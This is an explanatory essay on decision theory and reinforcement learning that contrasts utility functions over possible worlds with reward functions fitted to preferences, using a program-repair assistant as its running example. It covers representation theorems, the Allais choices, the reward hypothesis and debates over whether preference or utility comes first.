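# Utility over possible worlds and reward learned from preferences

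## What utilities, preferences, rewards and possible worlds are

A utility function assigns a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent wants more. It is central to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, uses a similar function, called a reward function, which scores what happens to the program at each step. Someone who builds an artificial agent can write either function by hand, or can repeatedly ask people to choose between options and fit a reward function to their choices.

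These concepts share much of their mathematics, and it is easy to confuse utility with reward. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the function takes whole worlds as input or only the part of a world that reaches the agent, and whether the numbers or the preferences come first.

### Worlds and the repair example

A possible world is a complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with a woman working at her desk. Her immediate situation is part of the situation in her house, which is part of the situation in her city, and so on up to a situation that includes everything, which is the actual world. If anything had gone differently, even in a distant star, a different possible world would have been the actual one. A world settles every fact across all of time, including facts nobody ever observes. Philosophers who assume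 possible worlds usually treat a proposition, a claim that may be true or false, as the set of worlds in which it is true.

Suppose a person asks a software assistant to repair a program and then report on it. The person cares only about whether the program works afterwards and what the report says. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Report: "working" | Report: "broken" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The program works** | 3 | 2 |
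| **The program is broken** | 0 | 1 |

A working program adds 2 to the utility, and a true report adds 1. Each cell contains a vast number of worlds that differ in other ways, such as the weather, but the person doesn't care about those differences, so each cell can stand for a single world. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* call such a cell a "concern", a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. The utilities belong to the person, and the designer has to get the assistant to act on them.

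### Preference, utility and scale

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. Some writers use the word for a mental attitude and others for a pattern of choice, and the two can differ. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone takes an apple rather than a banana because they wrongly believe the banana is made of wax. An onlooker can't infer from this choice how the person ranks apples against real bananas.

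A utility function connects preferences to uncertainty. A rational agent, on the standard theory, ranks each option *a* by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) · U(*w*), summed over all worlds *w*.

Utility in this sense covers whatever motivates the agent, which need not be pleasure or even welfare. A soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be maximising her utility if she most wants them to survive.

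On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so the labels 3, 2, 1, 0 and the labels 10, 2, 1, 0 describe the four worlds equally well. Such a scale is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain, but not when an option is a gamble. Suppose a careful option leads for certain to a working program with the report "broken", and a bold option leads with equal chances to the best world or the worst. The careful option has the higher expected utility under the first set of labels (2 against 1.5), but the bold option does under the second (5 against 2). If utility were only ordinal, the advice to maximise expected utility would depend on an arbitrary choice of labels.

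Expected utility therefore needs a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Temperature scales work the same way. The zero and unit of the Celsius scale are conventions, but if one gap is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. This is called an interval scale, and expected utility requires nothing more. Multiplying the four utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 35, 25, 15 and 5, and the careful option still wins, now by 25 to 20. Ratios between utilities mean nothing on an interval scale, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 (in Fahrenheit the two are 68 and 50). Utility does not need a natural zero, which a ratio scale such as length has. On the best-known theories, the agent's preferences between gambles determine the sizes of the gaps.

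### From pleasure to choice

This way of thinking about utility is fairly recent. Broome (1991) points out in *Utility* that the word means usefulness in plain English. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, narrowed it to the property of an object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". Later writers used the word for the feeling itself rather than the property of the object that produces it. Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often a degree of pleasure, and economists used it to explain preferences. On this view, a person prefers tea to coffee because tea gives them more pleasure.

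Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, so social scientists should use only the order in which people rank options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* credits this argument with making preference, rather than felt utility, the fundamental notion in the social sciences. John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in 1934 and argued for excluding cardinal utility from economics, though they still thought of preferences as real mental evaluations.

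In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to remove the mental part as well. He argued that once economists had stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, using it to explain behaviour was circular. For example, they would say that a person bought tea because it had more utility for her, but their evidence that it had more utility was that she bought it. He complained that even the newest theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". His alternative, which became known as revealed preference, starts from choices and requires only that they be consistent. A person who chooses A when B is available should choose B only when A is not available. An economist can check this against purchases without asking what anyone feels.

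On this view, a utility function is a convenient summary of consistent choices. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this kind of description to one in physics, in which a ball rolls down a slope "as if" to minimise an integral. The ball has no aim, but the description helps physicists predict its motion.

The programme was less successful as a theory of what preferences are. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in defining preference by choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and he may have changed his own mind later. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that there never was a single theory under that name, only a broad framework with several sharply different versions. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, brought back cardinal utility using preferences between uncertain prospects.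 Their utilities look like the old quantities of pleasure, but are derived from preferences, which are taken as basic.

### Policies, rewards and returns

When an agent acts over time, the full sequence of states and actions is called a history, and a finite piece of one is a trajectory. The agent usually has no direct access to the states, only to its observed history, which is the record so far of its own actions and observations. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and it can depend only on that record. One policy for the assistant is to run the tests, then report "working" if they pass and "broken" if they fail.

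A reward function gives a number to each step, and the return is the sum of these numbers. For long or endless tasks designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes the classical version of reinforcement learning as one in which the agent perceives its reward in every round, either through a separate input channel or by computing it from the interaction so far. Textbooks often write the reward as a function of the state of the environment, but the agent still receives the number, which then becomes part of its record. The same essay drops the standard assumption that the reward depends on what reaches the agent, and develops a variant in which the agent cannot perceive the reward and has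 to estimate it by experiment, possibly at some loss.

A utility function over worlds can depend on facts that never reach the assistant. Suppose the tests pass and the assistant reports "working", but the program has a fault that the tests miss and nobody ever discovers. This world has utility 0. A world with the same test results and the same report, but in which the program really works, has utility 3. The assistant receives the same information in both worlds, so a standard reward function must give both the same return.

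An agent's aims can also differ from its reward. *Utility ≠ Reward* distinguishes the reward signal of a reinforcement learning agent from the agent's own "utility function". Developers use the reward signal to shape the agent's policy during training, while the utility function describes what the trained agent pursues, if it pursues anything.

### Two questions, four positions

A utility function's input limits which preferences it can express. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily is indifferent between a red mug and a blue one and picks the red more or less arbitrarily. A little later, she turns down an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. No utility function over mugs and money fits this behaviour, because if the mugs have equal utility, she should prefer the blue mug plus £1. A function whose input also includes changes in what she owns does fit, because it can represent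 her dislike of giving up something she already has. Consumer theory usually limits the objects of choice to bundles of goods and services, but as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates, people also have preferences about who wins an election or whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico.

For an artificial agent, *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) considers two things a reward function could score: the agent's observations and its estimate of the state of the world. Scoring observations requires the designers to know in advance which observations would indicate success. It is also limited by partial observability, because the agent observes only part of what the designers care about. Scoring the estimate is closer to a utility over worlds, but the estimate can be wrong.

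None of this settles whether the numbers or the preferences come first. Each of the four combinations is coherent, and the repair example can illustrate all of them.

| | Utility first | Preference first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Worlds** | The designer writes down 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four worlds. The assistant's preferences follow from these numbers. | The person ranks the four worlds, and gambles between them, hidden faults included. The numbers summarise the ranking. |
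| **Observations** | The designer gives 1 point for passing tests and 0 for failing ones. The assistant's preferences follow from the points. | The person reads pairs of reports and picks the better of each pair. An engineer fits a score to the picks. |

A reward model, a trained network that estimates a reward from data on people's choices, belongs roughly in the lower right cell. A hand-written utility over worlds belongs in the upper left. These two cells differ in both answers, so someone who compares only them can easily blame the use of preferences for a failure caused by the restriction to observations.

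### When utility and reward translate into each other

A utility function takes worlds as input, while a reward function takes histories of what the agent has observed. An agent with a utility function and an agent with a reward function may still behave identically. In *Utility versus Reward function*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong works out when this happens. He treats each world as containing the agent's complete observed history, since the agent is part of the world. Many worlds can share the same history.

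If the task has a known, finite number of steps, the translation works in both directions. From reward to utility it is easy: give each world the total reward of the history it contains. The other direction needs a device. Fix some baseline policy, and let V(*h*) be the expected utility, given the observed history *h*, if the agent follows the baseline from then on. The reward for each step is the change in V that the step brings about:

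*r*ₜ = V(*h*ₜ) − V(*h*ₜ₋₁).

The agent's rewards sum to the expected utility at the end minus the expected utility at the start, because the intermediate terms cancel. The starting value doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the policy that maximises expected return also maximises expected utility.

In the repair example, let the assistant give the tests an even chance of passing. It gives the program a 0.9 chance of working if they pass and a 0.3 chance if they fail. The baseline is to report "working" whatever happens. Before the tests the chance that the program works is 0.6, so V is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The construction then gives these rewards:

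| Tests | Reward when the result arrives | Reward for reporting "working" | Reward for reporting "broken" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 2.7 − 1.8 = 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 − 2.7 = −0.8 |
| Fail | 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9 | 0 | 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4 |

An assistant that maximises these rewards reports "working" after a pass and "broken" after a failure. So does one that maximises expected utility directly.

The two functions are still different objects. After a pass and a report of "working", the total reward is 0.9 whether or not the program has a hidden fault, while the utility is 3 in one case and 0 in the other. The rewards also depend on the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, so if the tests turn out to be worse than the assistant assumed, someone has to recompute the rewards but not the utilities. The translation is not unique either. Armstrong notes that the utility may vary among worlds with the same history,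 provided its expected value over them stays the same, so we cannot tell from an agent's policy whether it cares about the program or only about the record.

When a task never ends, the equivalence between rewards and utilities holds fully in only one direction. Every bounded reward function with discounting still has an equivalent bounded utility function, but Armstrong proves the converse only for utilities that asymptotically ignore the future, meaning that after a long enough history nothing the agent does later can change the utility by much. His counterexample, put in terms of the assistant, is a utility of 1 if it never files a false report and 0 if it ever does. If the baseline policy always files false reports, expected utility under it is 0 at every step, so every reward is 0. The rewards then give the assistant no reason to be honest, even though permanent honesty would have utility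 1.

Using permanent honesty as the baseline fixes this case, but the penalty for the first false report then has to grow the later the report comes. The report always lowers expected utility by one unit, while discounting shrinks the penalty. With γ = 0.9, a false report a hundred steps away needs a penalty of nearly 38,000. Armstrong shows that a bounded utility function can require unbounded rewards.

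These results all assume a logically omniscient agent, one that computes every probability and expectation exactly. Real agents approximate, so the choice between a utility function and a reward function matters in practice. Armstrong advises using a utility function when the designers know which final outcomes they want but reaching them is difficult, and a reward function when they can recognise good local moves but don't know where the best ones lead.

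## From preferences to utility to reward: the theorems

Preferences give only a ranking of options. Representation theorems justify using numbers to represent that ranking by proving that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks options as if by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences between gambles with known probabilities, and Leonard Savage derived the probabilities as well. More recently, reinforcement learning researchers have worked out which further axioms allow a utility over whole histories to be written as a sum of rewards for single steps.

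### Utility from lotteries

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The lottery *p*A + (1 − *p*)B gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise, and A and B may themselves be lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from an agent's ranking of all lotteries over some set of outcomes. The ranking has to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
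- Transitivity: an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when they find *p*A + (1 − *p*)C at least as good as *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for any lottery C and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some probability *p* the agent is indifferent between B and *p*A + (1 − *p*)C.

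A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected *u*.

The proof works by calibration, measuring each outcome against the best and the worst. In the repair example, the best world has a working program reported as "working", and the worst has a broken program reported as "working". These two worlds can have any utilities, as long as the best world's is higher, say 3 and 0. By Continuity, some lottery between them is exactly as good as an honestly reported failure. If that lottery gives a 1/3 chance of the best world and a 2/3 chance of the worst, the honestly reported failure has utility 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1. If a working program reported as "broken" is exactly as good as a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the best world and a 1/3 chance of the worst, it has utility 2.

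These answers also show why the alternative labels 10, 2, 1 and 0 were wrong. The labels put the worlds in the right order, but they fit a person whose break-even chances are 1/5 and 1/10, and who would take the bold option that this person would turn down.

The next step is to show that the same numbers predict the ranking of every other lottery. Take a 3/4 chance of an honestly reported failure and a 1/4 chance of a working program with the report "broken". Independence allows the person to replace each outcome with the lottery between best and worst that they find equally good. The result is a lottery with only two outcomes, in which the chance of the best world is

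3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12.

Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best world, and Independence implies that a higher chance is better. On the 0–3 scale, a 5/12 chance becomes 1.25, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2). The argument assumes that the person cares only about overall probabilities, and so treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries the same as a single draw with the same chances.

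The values 3 and 0 were arbitrary, but the person's answers determined all the other utilities. The utilities therefore lie on an interval scale or, as the theorem is usually stated, are unique up to a positive linear change. The result doesn't support comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that two people could rank every lottery alike even if one thinks the outcomes range from hellish to wonderful and the other thinks they are all rather poor.

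Philosophers have disputed all four axioms. Completeness, for example, requires a person to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is doubtful that everyone can. If preference is defined by choice, as some economists define it, Completeness follows automatically, since a person has to choose something. It doesn't follow if preferences are judgements, and most of those who hold this view require only that a person could fill the gaps in their ranking without violating the other axioms.

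The usual defence of Transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. If they start with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. They end up with A again, but with less money. Some philosophers object that different features can matter in different comparisons. Speed may matter most when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C. Broome replies that if the comparison changes how good a car is for the buyer, the full description of the option should include the comparison.

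People cross the road to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny chance of death for $10. This behavior is consistent with continuity, which would seem to fail for someone who accepted no risk of death for that amount.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends Independence with the example of a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. If it shows heads, the agent gets C whatever they choose. If it shows tails, they get whichever of A or B they choose. The choice matters only if the coin shows tails, so an agent who prefers A to B should choose A.

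### Savage: probability and utility together

The theorem so far takes the probabilities as given, but nobody tells the person how likely it is that the tests have missed a fault. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) removes this limitation by deriving probabilities and utilities together from rational preferences. Ramsey had already sketched a similar result, but Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, credits Savage with the first rigorous derivation.

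Savage separated states, the ways the world might be that the agent can't control, from consequences, the things the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Suppose the assistant has finished its repair and the person must decide which report the assistant should file. The numbers in brackets are the person's utilities.

| Act | No hidden fault | Hidden fault |
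| --- | --- | --- |
| **Report "working"** | Works, "working" (3) | Broken, "working" (0) |
| **Report "broken"** | Works, "broken" (2) | Broken, "broken" (1) |
| **Constant act** | Works, "working" (3) | Works, "working" (3) |

If *p* is the probability that there is no hidden fault, the first report has expected utility 3*p* and the second 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. The person prefers the report "working" exactly when *p* is above 1/2, so we can infer from the preference which state they think more likely. Savage turned this kind of inference into a definition, by which someone thinks one event more probable than another if they would rather stake a prize on it.

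Six axioms make the definition work. First, the agent's ranking of acts must be complete and transitive. Second, if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event E does not occur, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. This is the sure-thing principle. Third, the agent must rank consequences the same way whichever state obtains. Fourth, it must prefer to bet on the same events whatever the prize. Fifth, it must not be indifferent between all acts. Sixth, for any strict preference between two acts and any consequence, it must be possible to divide the states so finely that attaching that consequence to any one part of either act does not reverse the preference.

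From such a ranking Savage derived a single probability function P and a utility function *u*, such that the agent ranks each act *f* by

U(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to a positive linear transformation. The probabilities are unique only if each consequence is assumed to have the same value in every state. Without that assumption, someone who thinks two states equally likely but cares twice as much about what happens in the first would make the same choices as someone who thinks the first twice as likely and cares equally about both.

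Savage's framework also requires states to be causally independent of the agent's action, as Bradley explains. "The program works" can't be a state when the person is deciding whether to order the repair, because the repair might affect whether it works.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, including acts that nobody could perform. The constant act in the table, for example, would bring about a working program even in the state where the program is broken. A person could perhaps imagine having such an option and say how much they would like it. But the ranking would then no longer summarize choices that an observer could watch them make, which was the appeal of starting from preferences. Richard Jeffrey's theory, with a theorem by Ethan Bolker, avoids impossible acts by ranking propositions instead.

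### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that lead many people to violate Independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the agent chooses between lotteries L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4. A random draw from a hundred numbered tickets determines the outcome.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
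| **L1** | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| **L2** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| **L3** | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| **L4** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. They say that when $2,400 is certain, a slightly better prize isn't worth the risk of getting nothing. With L3 and L4 they will probably win nothing either way, so the small extra risk seems worthwhile.

No utility function fits both preferences. If we set the utility of $0 to 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34*u*($2,400) > 0.33*u*($2,500), while preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse inequality. The table also shows where the preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Within each choice, the two lotteries give the same prize on tickets 35–100. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4.

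One reply is that people who choose this way are making a mistake. Savage reported that he chose this way himself at first, but changed his mind after setting out the tickets in a table.

Another reply is that the table describes the outcomes too coarsely. Winning nothing after giving up a certain $2,400 may be worse than winning nothing in a lottery that one expected to lose. If so, ticket 1 has different consequences in L1 and L3, and the preferences are consistent. This reply creates a problem in Savage's framework, because "nothing, after giving up a certain $2,400" becomes a consequence, and the agent has to rank an act that produces it in every state, including states where no certain $2,400 was on offer.

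Other theorists accept the choices as rational and weaken Independence. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent values a lottery by starting from its worst prize and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose utility equals dollars and the weight for a chance *p* is *p* to the power 1.2. L1 is then worth about 2,398 and L2 is worth 2,400, while L3 is worth about 661 and L4 about 658, so the agent prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as people commonly do.

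Whether the choices are mistakes makes little difference to someone who wants to learn what people value from what they choose. Even if Savage was right that they are, no utility function exactly fits the choices people actually make.

### From histories to rewards

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. This is now known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) establishes exactly which preferences make it true.

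Bowling and colleagues use finite histories of observations and actions as the outcomes. If an agent's ranking of lotteries over histories satisfies the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility *u*(*h*) for every history *h*. The utility function then takes as input only what the agent observed and did, rather than a complete world. They extend their result to rankings of what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes, but a fault that nobody ever discovers appears in neither record.

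Any utility over histories can be converted into a reward. As in Armstrong's translation, the reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step causes, but the agent may need to remember the whole history to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call Temporal γ-Indifference. Let *t* be a single step, and let *t*·A be the lottery A with step *t* added at the beginning of every history. The axiom requires a discount γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, such that adding the step multiplies the gap between any two lotteries by γ(*t*):

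*u*(*t*·A) − *u*(*t*·B) = γ(*t*) · [*u*(A) − *u*(B)].

An agent can express this equality without numbers, as indifference between two mixed lotteries. In the simplest case, γ(*t*) = 1, a coin toss decides which of two histories the agent gets, and one of them starts with an extra hour of testing. The agent must not mind which one has the extra hour, even if one history is far better than the other.

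To derive the reward, give the empty history, which has no steps, a utility of 0, and put it in place of B. Let *r*(*t*) be the utility of a history containing only the step *t*. The equation becomes

*u*(*t*·A) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) · *u*(A).

Applying the same rule to each later step gives *r*(*t*₁) + γ(*t*₁)*r*(*t*₂) + γ(*t*₁)γ(*t*₂)*r*(*t*₃) + …. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any preferences with such a representation satisfy all five axioms.

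The preferences fix the discounts, and they fix the rewards up to multiplication by a positive number. We can no longer add a constant to the rewards, because a bonus at every step could make longer histories better than shorter ones. We can measure the discount by comparing a step with the same step taken twice. If the step has utility 2 on its own and 3.8 when repeated, then 3.8 = 2 + 2γ, so γ is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that builds the whole reward function from preferences of this sort, but it needs break-even probabilities, which a simple choice between two options doesn't provide.

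Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had approached the same problem with a condition they call memorylessness. Under this condition, once an agent has reached a given state, its past doesn't affect how it ranks possible futures. Bowling and colleagues show that their own axiom amounts to memorylessness if the discount can exceed 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also study two stronger conditions that each give utility a simpler form.

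| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a history | What remains free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Memorylessness:** the past doesn't affect the ranking of futures | The reward for the first step, plus a positive multiplier times the utility of the rest | The scale of the rewards |
| **Additivity:** the past affects neither the ranking of futures nor the gaps between them | The plain sum of the rewards | The scale of the rewards |
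| **Path-obliviousness:** only the change from the first state to the last matters | The potential of the last state minus the potential of the first | The scale and zero of the potential |

The potential in the last row assigns a number to each state. Chess fits this row because only the final position counts, but gymnastics doesn't, because the judges score the whole performance.

The repair example shows how easily memorylessness can fail. Suppose perfect tests first reveal whether the program works, and the assistant then files its report. The person prefers the report "working" after a pass and "broken" after a failure. If the state at the time of the report doesn't include the test result, the past has reversed the ranking of futures, and no Markov reward represents the person's utilities. If the state does include the result, a reward of 2 for a working program and 1 for a true report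 represents them, with totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Whether a Markov reward exists can therefore depend on what the designer includes in the state.

Even when preferences are memoryless, a fixed discount may not represent them. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities of 100, 0 and 50 to staying on the low, middle and high paths, and further utilities to four routes that include jumps. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the utilities of the high path and the four routes imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs with every fixed discount below 1.

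The assigned utilities don't seem irrational, and they satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms. The axioms lead to a discount that depends on the state and action and may exceed 1, provided the distant future eventually counts for less. Pitis applies the axioms to pairs of a state and a policy rather than to histories, because a history leaves out risks that didn't materialise. If an agent narrowly avoids a dangerous region, the history doesn't show how the agent would have behaved there.

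Pitis also proves that for any fixed discount below 1 there is a reward function under which the truly best policy is still optimal and has the correct value. But this reward function can misrank inferior policies, so an agent that never finds the best policy, as may well happen in a complex environment, could prefer the worse of two imperfect ones.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from the designer's task rather than axioms. A task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

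Their main example has two states, X and Y, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent should take a different action in each state, and either way of doing so is acceptable. For simplicity, suppose that the agent alternates between X and Y whatever it does. Let V(1,2) be the value of taking action 1 in X and action 2 in Y, and define the other values in the same way. Then for any reward function

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2),

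because each side contains the reward for each action in each state once, with the same discounting. If the two acceptable policies are both optimal, the left side is twice the highest possible value. The right side must equal it, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or the way actions lead from state to state doesn't help. If both actions are optimal in both states, every combination of them is optimal.

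Ordinary requests can have this structure. A programmer may not care whether the assistant indents code with tabs or spaces, as long as it uses the same one in every file. The value of using tabs in one file then depends on what the assistant does in the others, and a reward for the current file alone can't express this preference.

Inexpressible tasks are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists, but it requires a known environment. They prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even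 if no single reward function works in all of them.

Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state example to a violation of Temporal γ-Indifference. As in the repair example, a larger state can solve the problem, for instance one that records which kind of indentation the assistant used first. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so a reward that depends on too much of the past becomes hard to learn. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, however, that a designer who already knows exactly which action the agent should take in every state can always write a suitable Markov reward, which gives 1 for the right action and −1 for any other.

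Other goals conflict with the original four axioms, and enlarging the state doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a manager wants as many repaired programs as possible, provided that the chance of a false report stays at or below 10%. Plan A repairs one program with no risk of a false report. Plan B repairs three with a 15% risk, so the manager prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the assistant carries out the chosen plan or does nothing. Plan B's overall risk falls to 7.5%, within the limit, so the manager now prefers B. This reversal violates Independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate Continuity too.

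Completeness is hard to reconcile with goals that a person can't compare. An autonomous taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and a single reward function requires a definite rate of exchange between them. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must therefore reject both incomparable and incommensurable goals. One can instead give up Continuity and represent a preference by a list of numbers, so that no amount of punctuality makes up for a loss of safety. This ranking is still complete, but no single reward function represents it.

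## Whether utility can come before preference

The representation theorems link preferences to expected utility, but they don't settle which explains the other. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, calls people who start from preferences constructivists. They think probabilities are only a way of representing patterns in a coherent preference ranking. Realists think a person's degrees of belief are psychologically real and help cause that person's preferences. Elliott is mainly concerned with belief, but the same disagreement arises about utility.

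### The case for starting from choice

The behavioural reading of decision theory follows Samuelson's 1938 proposal in treating preferences as patterns of actual or hypothetical choice. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of this view in "The case for mindless economics" (2008). According to Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Gul and Pesendorfer hold that two economic theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent, whatever they seem to imply about the mind.

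The main attraction of the behavioural reading is its generality. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the behavioural reading covers all these cases because it requires only that the choices be consistent.

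Critics object that if preferring coffee to tea is just choosing coffee over tea, the preference can't explain the choice. Thoma replies that the preferences in decision theory would explain very little even if they were mental states. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, when both are available each time. She would have chosen the same drink each morning even if the one she chose had been slightly harder to get, so she wasn't indifferent. No consistent preference between "coffee" and "tea" fits this behaviour. A theorist can restore consistency only by describing the outcomes in much more detail, for instance as "coffee on a morning with no important meeting, when the milk isn't running out".

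The ordinary and far simpler explanation is that she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. A theorist can infer this desire from the pattern of her choices without assuming she has an attitude toward each detailed outcome. Someone making coffee half asleep has probably never formed such an attitude. Thoma also imagines a child who swaps one picture card for another and, when asked why, answers "because I preferred it". We learn almost nothing from this answer, since we wanted to know what the child liked about the card.

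Thoma concedes that a theorist has to describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. Otherwise, someone who turns down a banana because they think it is wax will seem to dislike bananas. So even the behavioural reading needs some assumptions about the mind, though only about beliefs and perceptions.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, favours treating beliefs and utilities as real when the aim is to describe how people behave. But he argues that the behavioural reading, which constructs them from preferences, is indispensable when the aim is to say how people should behave. One reason to think so is that if utilities are quantities in someone's head, we need an argument for ranking gambles by their average utility rather than, say, giving extra weight to the worst outcome. We don't need that argument if utilities are constructed from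 preferences, because the only advice is then to have preferences that satisfy the axioms, and the theorem shows that such preferences rank gambles by average utility.

### Representation and reality

Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that the theorems can't support advice in this way. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. Similarly, a theorem that lets us represent someone as maximising expected utility doesn't show that they do.

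Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and we then replace his beliefs and desires with those of his enemy Moriarty but leave his preferences unchanged. Holmes no longer maximises expected utility, because his preferences don't fit his new beliefs and desires. But the theorem uses only his preferences, so it still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities.

The problem also arises in giving advice. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of old single malt whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If rationality requires only that he can be represented as a maximiser, he has done nothing wrong, provided he behaves as some possible puritan would.

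A defender of the theorems can close the gap by assuming that the functions a theorem assigns to a person are that person's real degrees of belief and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this assumption is an empirical claim or a definition. As an empirical claim about actual people, it fits the evidence poorly. Some drivers go three miles out of their way to save ten cents a gallon, even though the extra fuel costs more than they save. Many people will cross town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. We could fit utilities to these choices by counting every passing impulse as something the person values, but utility would then no longer measure what the person wants. The claim could be limited to people who satisfy all the axioms, but psychologists have never studied such people, so there is no evidence for it.

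Treating the assumption as a definition creates a different problem. If "utility" just means whatever the theorem assigns, anyone who has utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so telling them to do so would no longer be advice. Most real people would also have no utilities at all, because they violate the axioms.

This argument doesn't affect an economist who uses utilities only to summarise or predict choices. It also doesn't prove that utilities exist in the mind. Meacham and Weisberg suggest treating utilities as theoretical notions that are refined from everyday ideas of desire and that psychologists have yet to show are real.

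### Rival numbers for the same preferences

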